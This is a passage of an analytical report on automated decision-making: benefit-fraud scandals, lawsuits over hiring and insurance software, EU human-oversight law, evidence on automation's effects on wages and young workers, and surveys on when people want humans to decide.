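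People were mostly responsible for what happened next. Fraud teams, some of which did not use the model, treated all customers of certain childcare agencies as suspects. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit if they could not account for a small part of the costs. A parent who received €10,000 and failed to pay €100 of her own share could owe the entire €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents grossly negligent or deliberately dishonest, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

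The affair pushed tens of thousands of families into debt, many of them with a migrant background. Authorities took more than a thousand children from affected families into care, though it is hard to tell how many would have stayed at home without the debts. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

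The model helps explain which parents came under suspicion, but not why suspicion ruined them. A fairer model would have spread the same treatment more evenly. Of the three, the Dutch affair is the clearest warning against counting officials as a safeguard, because officials and judges themselves applied the harshest rule for years.

### How a rule becomes a civil-rights problem

If a developer trains software on a prejudiced caseworker's past decisions and an agency uses it nationwide, her prejudice affects everyone who applies, not just the people whose files she handles. Australia's human rights commissioner told a Senate inquiry that AI can replicate human error, often at large scale, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*. The inquiry also heard about an Amazon recruitment tool that learned from résumés sent mostly by men and marked down women who applied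 for technical jobs.

A screening tool can produce such a result without anyone intending it. If it passes 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, women pass at 60 percent of the men's rate. American regulators have long treated a figure below 80 percent as a warning sign of disparate impact. The employer then has to show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. A reviewer who reads one file at a time cannot see this disparity, as in the experiments with biased hiring advice.

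The same inquiry heard that bias is easier to find in a machine than in a person. An auditor can run 10,000 test applications through a hiring tool overnight, but could not give that many to a hiring manager. Finding bias does not remove it, however, and the Australian research centre on automated decision-making told the senators that efforts to control bias at the output level had not yet proved effective.

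Robodebt and MiDAS also shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the person, by treating a missing reply as evidence against them. Normally, an agency that claims a debt has to prove it. A deadline that is the same for everyone is hardest on people who have moved, are ill or have no internet connection, because they are less likely to answer a letter, and they are often the people the benefit is meant to help.

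A claimant may also have an explanation that the form doesn't allow for. Michigan found cases in which an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, but the person had earned none of them in the weeks they claimed benefits. One phone call to the employer could have settled this, but MiDAS required claimants to choose from a list of answers, and there was often nobody to make the call.

### Suing the software company and the insurer

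Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests nobody read his application, though a simple rule, such as a required qualification, could also have produced the rejection. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

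In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday* proceed, although Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. She reasoned that employers had handed Workday part of the job of rejecting applicants, which could make the company their agent. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. That group could be very large, since Workday had said that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

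Those rulings decided who could be sued and who could join, but not whether the software discriminates. Workday could still ask the court to break up the group after both sides had exchanged evidence. The agency theory matters whatever the outcome, because without it an applicant whom one program screened out at 100 companies might have to sue each of them separately, while each company blamed the vendor. Much now depends on private lawsuits like this one, because President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

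Patients' families sued the health insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer used it to cut off payment for elderly patients against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue, because the insurer had said in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

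The complaint alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If both figures are right, about 200 of every 100,000 people refused cover would appeal and more than 180 would win. A right of appeal therefore corrects very few errors when hardly anyone uses it. The reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 99,800 denials, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

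### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

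An organisation might try to escape Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the computer produced. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

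Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

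California banned AI-only firing decisions in 2026. As with Article 22, the ban's value depends on how much the person overseeing the decision has to do. Chiodo and colleagues argue that European law does not adequately distinguish between forms of human involvement. Someone who can only stop a process may satisfy a requirement for a human in the loop, as may someone who works through a case with the machine.

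European data protection authorities say that meaningful human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar standard to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic.

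The benefit cases suggest two further requirements. A reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, such as payslips, because checking averaged income against the same average will always confirm it. The review also has to come before the harm, since a person may otherwise lose months of wages before winning a dispute. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency generally stop recovering a debt while someone is disputing it.

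### Is there a right to a human decision?

Inquiries and lawsuits leave out both automated systems that pay benefits correctly and ordinary human decisions. A caseworker who turns away one family in ten because of their surname may never face an inquiry, because no program records the rule she uses.

There is other evidence that people discriminate. In an American experiment published in 2004, economists sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with typically white names got about 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The Virginia judges who treated white defendants with high risk scores more leniently are another example. These findings make it unsafe to assume that a person would have been fairer than a biased machine, though they don't excuse the machine's bias.

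*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, finds no argument strong enough to support a general right to have a human make the decision. Accuracy cannot justify the right, because machines make fewer mistakes than people at some tasks. People's wish to take part and hear reasons is not enough either, since they can submit evidence to an automated process and many human officials explain very little. A human decision also doesn't guarantee that each case is judged entirely on its own merits, because people rely on generalisations too. Huq thinks there are usually better remedies for wider harms to society than putting a person in charge of each decision.

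He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. This would have helped against MiDAS, whose findings of fraud were mostly wrong, but it would protect individuals less completely. If a well-calibrated system gives each of 100 people a 90 percent chance of having committed fraud, about ten of them are innocent, and they need a way to prove it. Somebody has to consider what they say, though a human doesn't have to make every decision.

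In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others required meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them assume abilities that the evidence shows people lack, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and correcting its bias. Worse, promising oversight can make a flawed tool seem acceptable, and the agency and the vendor can then blame the official when it fails.

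Green is right about the assumption, but the evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Allegheny County's child-protection staff, who had information besides the scores, noticed many faulty ones. His argument is strongest where the reviewer has only the machine's output. Under his proposal, before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then have a say.

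Human oversight can be defended on the grounds that it shouldn't depend on a lone reviewer. Gaube and colleagues treat it as work spread across people and organisations. An auditor can compare approval rates between groups, and a tribunal can hear a witness. If an agency publishes its rules, an outside lawyer can notice if they are illegal. The Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review, publication of business rules and algorithms for independent scrutiny, and a body with power to audit automated decisions.

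But Australia already had institutions that were supposed to catch such failures. The Ombudsman, whom officials had misled, concluded in April 2017 that Robodebt complied with the law, and the scheme continued for more than two years after that. Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings but did not change the scheme, which went on issuing thousands of other debts. Because the tribunal did not publish such first-instance decisions, other recipients could not learn from them. The commission therefore also recommended publishing important rulings and giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information.

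An agency can check a random sample of a system's decisions to find out whether it is failing, without waiting for appeals. Michigan did review findings that nobody had contested, but only years after the system made them. At the reversal rate in that review, a random sample of 20 computer-decided cases from the first month would have contained about 17 wrong findings. Reviewers would have had to call claimants and employers to catch the errors, because anyone applying the same logic trees would have reached the same findings.

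## Labour-market data: who loses when tools replace workers

Software that decided every benefit claim correctly would be good for claimants, but it could put the clerks who used to decide claims out of work. The clerks might instead end up better off, because an employer that saves money on one task may expand and need more people for others.

### How output can rise while a wage falls

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each done by whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. In *A task-based approach to inequality* (2022), they define automation as the use of new technology that widens the range of tasks capital (machines and software) can perform.

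Automation takes tasks away from a group of workers, which lowers demand for their labour. It also makes production cheaper, so output grows and employers need more of the work that people still do. New tasks can raise demand too, as when robotaxis created a need for remote assistants. A simplified version of the wage equation in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025) is

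wage = output × group's share of tasks / number of workers in the group

Suppose 100 clerks, 100 technicians and some machines produce goods worth $50,000 a day. New software takes over a quarter of the clerks' tasks, and output rises by a fifth.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Clerks' share of tasks | 40% | 30% |
| Technicians' share of tasks | 40% | 40% |
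| Machines' share of tasks | 20% | 30% |
| Daily wage of a clerk | $200 | $180 |
| Daily wage of a technician | $200 | $240 |

Total wages rise from $40,000 to $42,000, but each clerk earns 10 percent less. Output grows by a fifth, but it would have to grow by a third for clerks to earn as much as before. If new tasks brought the clerks' share back up to 35 percent at the same output, each would earn $210. Some clerks might also compete for technicians' work, which would shift part of the loss to technicians.

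### Wage inequality before ChatGPT

In a 2022 article in *Econometrica*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated that task displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in average pay differences between these groups from 1980 to 2016.

No statistical agency records which tasks machines have taken over, so economists inferred it. They identified industries where automation had reduced labour's share of income, and assigned the losses to groups of workers who did a lot of routine work in those industries. Groups with more displacement had slower wage growth, and real wages fell for many less-educated men.

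In their 2025 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounted for 52 percent of the rise in inequality between groups but added only 0.3 to 1.3 percent to productivity over the 36 years they studied. Automation can therefore cause large losses for some workers without producing large gains for everyone else.

In *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression*, Lawrence Mishel (2022) argues that there has been no basis since the mid-1990s for treating automation as a significant cause of wage inequality. The Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* gives two of the main reasons. About 60 percent of the growth in wage inequality is among people with the same level of education. The extra pay for a college degree also hardly grew after 2000, while the gap between high and middle earners widened faster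 than before.

The first objection limits what the estimate means but does not refute it. If differences between groups made up 40 percent of the growth in inequality, explaining 52 percent of that part would account for about a fifth of the total. The true share may be larger, because 500 detailed groups capture more of the differences than education alone does. The second objection is stronger, because an average over 36 years could hide a large effect before 2000 and a small one afterwards.

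The technology think tank ITIF (2021) points to other changes that began around 1981, including weaker unions and more low-skilled immigration. In the *Econometrica* article, the link between displacement and wages remained after accounting for the decline of unions. But groups that lost tasks to machines may also have lost ground for reasons that no statistical control fully captures.

The data end six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They cover technology such as welding robots and office software, which mostly took over work done by people without degrees. Language models can do many tasks that graduates do, so the earlier estimates cannot show who will lose from the use of these models.

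### A gap among the youngest workers

The most closely watched evidence on current AI comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms until June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

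The paper found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms it studied grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations have 89 young workers for every 100 they started with. If they had kept pace with the others they would have 110, which gives the paper's headline shortfall of 19 percent.

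The 19 percent shortfall arose mainly because exposed occupations hired fewer young people, not because 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment at that age fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline. Departures from the exposed occupations also fell, by at least as much as in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised them. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

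The size of the gap depends on what else the analysis accounts for. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using data from firms that ADP had served since 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Allowing for differences in | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
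| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| All of these | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, but it's hard to say whether the larger or the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer. If AI hurts them because it is good at what colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

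The pandemic also complicates the starting point. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, and young workers' employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points, leaving it roughly 17 points below its level before the boom.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which could easily be chance, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country, so multiplying the 19 percent by the number of young Americans would not give a reliable estimate of lost jobs.

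### Remote work as a rival explanation

Occupations that are more exposed to AI also tend to be better suited to remote work. Software developers rank high on both, while electricians and janitors rank low. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, measured a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers prefer experienced workers.

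A study examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a smaller share of new hires going to junior workers. By 2025, that share had fallen by about five percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation above the average on either measure than in those one standard deviation below it. When the analysis included both factors, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could have been due to chance. Firms and regions that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

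OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis which found that AI did not explain rising unemployment among young graduates. The analysis also found that employers were less likely to hire them for jobs that can be done remotely. Temple University (2026) reports that a working paper by the economist Joshua Mask found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

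The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Harvard economist David Deming notes that junior hiring began to fall several months before ChatGPT's release. He suggests in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the two explanations may be connected. Once a junior employee's work arrives and leaves as files and messages, an employer can more easily give it to software.

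Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The results may differ because the ADP data come from payrolls, while Lambert and Schindler used online résumés. The two studies also define "junior" differently, with the payroll study using age and the résumé study using position and work history.

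The strongest evidence for AI's role comes from comparing how people use it. Anthropic classifies requests to its Claude models by whether the person hands over a task or works through it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation of task-replacing use in an occupation, but had no reliable link with collaborative use. The analysis did not control for education or remote work, so it does not rule out either as an explanation.

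Remote work probably explains some of the early decline, since ChatGPT did not yet exist. It is less convincing as the only reason the shortfall in the ADP data grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, although slow changes in how firms train people could have effects that appear later. Lambert and Schindler do not claim to have ruled out large effects of AI, and their data stop in 2025. The economist Jed Kolko, quoted by Good Morning America, calls the research "collectively inconclusive".

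If employers are hiring fewer beginners because remote work makes them harder to supervise, they can bring beginners into the office or train managers to supervise them from a distance. Neither step helps if software now does the beginners' work. Whatever the cause, an office that hires few beginners now will have fewer experienced people to check its software in ten years.

### Exposure and actual losses by group

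An occupation is exposed to AI if the technology could do or speed up many of its tasks. Exposure does not show whether employers have bought AI tools, cut staff because of them, or hired more people because the work became cheaper. At ADP's client firms, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent among workers aged 35 to 49 but fell among workers in their early twenties. A count of exposed jobs would not show this difference between age groups.

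Comparing workers by education also shows a difference between exposure and loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that young American graduates are considerably more likely than young people without degrees to work in exposed occupations. But unemployment has risen in both groups over the past three years, which suggests that a weak job market explains at least part of the graduates' trouble. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30, so experience may offer less protection there.

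Women are more exposed than men on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present this as something to monitor, not as proof that women have lost more work. Their main results and those of Lambert and Schindler are not broken down by race or disability, so a serious loss in a small group might not show up in the averages.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes an approach by Manning and Aguirre that is more useful than measuring exposure alone. They examine which groups and places are exposed and which could adapt after losing work. For example, two clerks may have equally exposed jobs, but one with savings and many nearby employers could adapt more easily than one with neither.

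The share of new hires going to junior workers fell in all four countries that Lambert and Schindler examined. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, also reports that other researchers found less hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain from 2022. In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. All five countries are rich, so these results are a poor guide to places where call centres and back-office work employ a larger share of people.

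### Tools that assist and tools that replace

Brynjolfsson argued in 2022 that developers risk a "Turing Trap" when they try to make machines that imitate people. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposed test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. An employer can replace a worker with a machine that imitates her, and she then loses the bargaining power that got her a share of the gains. If a tool lets her do something new, the employer still needs her. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson similarly argue for tools that create new tasks for workers, and they want tax rules to stop favouring machines over employees.

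The ADP data give this argument some support, because employment was flat or rising where people mostly used AI collaboratively. But the same tool can assist one worker and replace another. A senior lawyer who drafts contracts with AI keeps her job and may earn more, while her firm stops hiring the trainees who used to write first drafts. A developer who considers only whether the tool benefits its user will miss the loss of these trainee jobs.

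Full replacement can also be better for customers. People who cannot afford a lawyer may prefer software that completes a routine form on its own, even if a lawyer would do it slightly better. Requiring a person to check every form would keep the price high and might leave these customers with no help. ITIF warns that measures to limit automation, such as taxes on robots, would slow productivity growth.

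Lower prices can raise employment. Suppose a tool halves the labour needed for each form, and the price falls as a result. If customers then order three times as many forms, the firm needs 50 percent more staff, but if they order only 20 percent more, it needs 40 percent fewer. The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which varies widely between services.

Replacing a worker with a machine can save a firm money but make the economy worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo focus on rents, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere, which may come from a union contract or a licensing rule. They estimate that automation displaced people from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives. If a worker earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, a machine that does her job for $24 an hour saves the firm $3 an hour. But the machine uses $24 of resources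 to free labour worth only $20, so the economy loses $4 an hour.

Their definition of rents excludes extra pay for danger. If a miner earns $27 instead of $20 because the work is hazardous, the additional $7 compensates for a real risk, and a machine that removes the hazard can be worth its price. The case for replacement is much stronger for a truck driver in a dangerous pit than for a clerk whose job is safe and well paid. Replacing the driver can still leave him poorer, and he does not benefit from the mine's savings unless somebody arranges to share them.

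### The jobs that oversight creates

Remote supervision is one of the new tasks that could offset these losses, but the offset seems small for robotaxis. Waymo has 70 remote agents on duty around the clock, which is equivalent to about 294 full-time jobs at 40 hours a week. If its cars average 15 mph, human drivers would need about 267,000 hours to cover the 4 million miles they drive each week, or roughly 6,700 full-time jobs. That is one remote job for every 23 driving jobs. About half the agents are in the Philippines, so only around 150 of the remote jobs would be in the United States.

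The comparison leaves out people who clean, charge, repair and recover the cars, and those who work on the software. It also overstates the number of drivers displaced if cheaper or more convenient rides attract passengers who would not have taken a taxi. But a company has a strong incentive to use fewer remote agents as its software improves.

Depot work is more local but not necessarily better. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots, who described a strict job hierarchy. The contractor was at level one, managing zones of a parking lot and dealing with what passengers left behind, including human waste. This is one person's account in a publication openly hostile to Waymo, so it cannot establish typical conditions, but it describes work that a count of remote agents would not include.

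Little public evidence shows what these jobs pay or how many go to former drivers. A driver in San Francisco cannot take a remote job in the Philippines, and one who drove a taxi to choose his own hours may not want a depot job with fixed shifts. A city that wants oversight jobs to make up for drivers' lost work could require robotaxi companies seeking permits to report the hours and wages of remote and depot staff, including contractors, and how many of them used to drive for a living.

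## Surveys: what people say they want humans to decide

Most people have no say in whether an employer or agency automates decisions about them. Surveys can show what kinds of automation they would accept, but their answers depend heavily on whether the question is about an AI that advises a human decision-maker or one that decides alone.

### How far people trust AI

The largest recent survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran it, partly with money from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG.

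The researchers asked people how willing they were to trust AI, in general or in one of three specific uses, which they assigned at random. Overall, 46 percent were willing. The figure was 57 percent in emerging economies and 39 percent in advanced ones, and ranged from 79 percent in Nigeria to 25 percent in Finland. But 72 percent accepted the use of AI at least moderately, so at least a quarter accepted AI without being willing to trust it.

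Trust in AI has fallen as its use has grown. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent in two years, and the share who felt worried rose from 49 to 62 percent.

American surveys from 2026 also found more worry than enthusiasm. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 52 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. These answers describe a general mood, so an agency could not use them to determine which of its decisions need a person.

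### Medicine, hiring, parole and driving

Gillespie and colleagues found that 52 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 42 percent in human resources. The question described doctors or managers using the AI's output to inform their own decisions, so the figures measure trust in AI with a human in the loop. The researchers suggest that healthcare scored higher partly because people trust doctors.

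Support for using AI in decisions about people drops sharply when no human supervises it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Between 45 and 54 percent, depending on the decision, wanted AI kept out altogether. Thirty-four percent would let it assist with hiring, and 26 percent with parole.

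The medical question in this survey was about who gets treated first, which is both a technical judgement and a judgement about what patients deserve or need. People who trust AI to help diagnose a disease may not trust it to rank the waiting list.

Rutgers used volunteers from online panels and weighted their answers to match the population, so small differences between decisions may not be reliable. The finding that few people support unsupervised decisions is more reliable, and it matches an earlier result in Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*, where 7 to 9 percent of New Jersey residents said AI should make the final decision in the same five areas.

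People are more willing to accept AI when the task sounds technical. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports a Pew survey in which 74 percent said AI should play a role in weather forecasting and 70 percent said it should help detect financial crime. But detecting financial crime also means accusing people, so answers may depend on whether respondents picture a bank catching a thief or Michigan's fraud software penalising people for honest mistakes.

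Driving is harder to compare with these decisions because the main worry is physical danger. The American motoring organisation AAA reported in 2025 that about six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13 percent would trust one. A good safety record could reduce that fear without changing how people feel about automated parole decisions.

### Differences between groups

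People who have faced discrimination might want either a human or a machine to protect them from the other's bias. Pew's February 2026 survey gives results by race and ethnicity, which is only a rough substitute for asking about discrimination. The table shows how people expected AI to affect them personally over the next 20 years. Most of the rest expected equal good and harm.

| US adults | Positive | Negative | Not sure |
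|---|---|---|---|
| White | 21% | 33% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 23% | 26% | 24% |
| Black | 20% | 26% | 27% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 41% | 20% | 10% |

Black adults were less likely than white adults to expect harm and more likely to be unsure. Among women, 17 percent expected a positive effect and 33 percent a negative one, while men were about evenly split.

These figures are about AI in general, and someone can expect to benefit from a chatbot but still object to an automated loan refusal. A narrower Pew survey from December 2022 asked about hiring. Among Americans who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, about half thought wider use of AI would reduce it, though Black respondents were more likely than others to expect AI to make it worse.

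YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens in March and April how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, and 32 percent said a great deal or a fair amount. The figure for ethical decisions was 23 percent. Neither question shows whether people would trust a human official more. To find out, researchers could ask people whether an employer or agency had treated them unfairly, then describe the same decision to everyone and randomly vary whether a person or a machine makes it.

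### What workers want to hand over

Workers, unlike most of the public, know the tasks in question. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The study covered 844 tasks that people do on computers, and 52 AI experts rated current systems' ability to do them.

The researchers asked workers, if an AI system could do a task completely, how much they would want it to do the task for them, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average answer was above 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks, which the researchers counted as a positive attitude. That is generous, because 3 meant "moderately" and only about 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 ("a lot") or higher. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to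 automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation they thought might put them out of work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks averaged above 3.

A second question used the paper's Human Agency Scale, which measures how much human involvement a task needs.

| Level | Role of the human |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because the AI handles the task entirely by itself |
| H2 | Gives minimal input so that the AI performs at its best |
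| H3 | Works as an equal partner, and the two do better than either alone |
| H4 | Gives input that the AI needs to complete the task |
| H5 | Stays involved continuously, because the AI cannot function otherwise |

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9 percent of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5 percent and a lower level for about a quarter. Experts put most of the work of computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents at H1. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mainly chose H5.

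Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the level of involvement they desire. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is partly a question of fact. A worker who chose H4 may have wanted to stay involved or may just have thought AI was bad at the task. In recorded interviews, workers who expressed concerns mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability most often, ahead of losing their jobs.

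The experts' ratings are also an imprecise standard, because the experts agreed only moderately with one another (0.51, where 1 is perfect). They also rated the systems of early 2025. Newer systems can do more, so experts would probably now put many tasks at a lower level on the scale.

H3, a partnership between the worker and the AI, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Its definition assumes synergy, meaning that the two together do better than either alone, which most of the laboratory experiments did not find. Workers may still have good reasons to want a partnership, such as keeping their skills or enjoying the work, but employers can't assume that it will give the best results.

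### Where developers draw the line

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they did not want it to handle. They sorted 1,535 answers from 448 developers into five levels of AI autonomy. At the second level, AI only makes suggestions. At the third, AI does the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer approves it. At the fourth, AI goes ahead unless the developer vetoes it, which moves the developer from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

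In 74 percent of the answers, developers would not let AI act without human sign-off. They accepted full automation in 16 percent and automation with a human veto in 10 percent. Developers typically accepted AI-written code and tests subject to their approval. For design, planning, and work such as mentoring and communication, they typically wanted only suggestions. One objected to AI mentoring because "relationships are important".

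Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One said that approving a change in code review "puts my name on it". Willingness to give up sign-off depended more on whether developers saw the task as part of who they were, and on how demanding it was. If a developer had a 26 percent chance of giving up sign-off, a one-standard-deviation increase in how central the task was to their identity would lower that chance to about 22 percent, while the same increase in how demanding it was would raise it to about 30 percent.

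These effects are modest. All the factors the researchers measured, including the type of task, explained only about 7 percent of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Accountability had no detectable link with the overall level of autonomy, only with the step from accepting suggestions to accepting finished work.

The effect of demanding work is still a concern for oversight because it suggests that developers with the most to check may be the most willing to stop checking. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend giving AI the repetitive work and leaving developers the hard tasks that build judgement. This resembles Bainbridge's advice to keep plant operators in practice.

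All the developers worked for one company that promotes AI, which probably made them more open to it than developers elsewhere. The survey's wording may have made them seem less open, since asking people what they do not want AI to handle encourages them to name something. The researchers emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses, but dropped 412 because the written answers had too little content. The developers who remained may therefore have had unusually strong views.

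### Being heard and having someone answerable

People may still want humans to help decide even when AI is more accurate. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll of 1,397 US adults. Pollsters asked respondents whose reading of medical scans they would rely on if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent chose AI and a human together, 14 percent a human alone and 3 percent AI alone.

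Most of those answers do not show that people would give up accuracy for human contact. Respondents were told that AI was better than a human, not that it was better than a human and AI together, and many people reasonably expect two readers to catch more than one would. The 14 percent who chose a human alone are the clearest case of people who either valued something besides accuracy or did not believe the proof.

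Experiments on perceived fairness can separate these motives better, because researchers change who makes a decision and keep the rest the same. In Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), people read about workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They considered the two equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but thought the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating people. They doubted that it had the necessary intuition, and some found being evaluated by a machine dehumanising.

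*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether a hearing affects how fair people consider an AI judge. Participants considered a human judge fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and a decision they could understand. The human judge's advantage seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts that an AI would let people speak. This supports Huq's argument that people can take part in a process without a human making the decision. However, the participants were judging imaginary cases, and someone about to lose their home might care more about whether the judge is human.

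People also need someone to hold responsible, and a hearing does not provide that. An AI system can accept evidence and produce reasons, but it cannot lose its job or face a court for ignoring the evidence. The Microsoft developers saw the same issue, but as the people who would have to answer for the work. A public agency could meet both needs without having an official decide every case, by offering a hearing on request and naming a senior official responsible for the system's errors.

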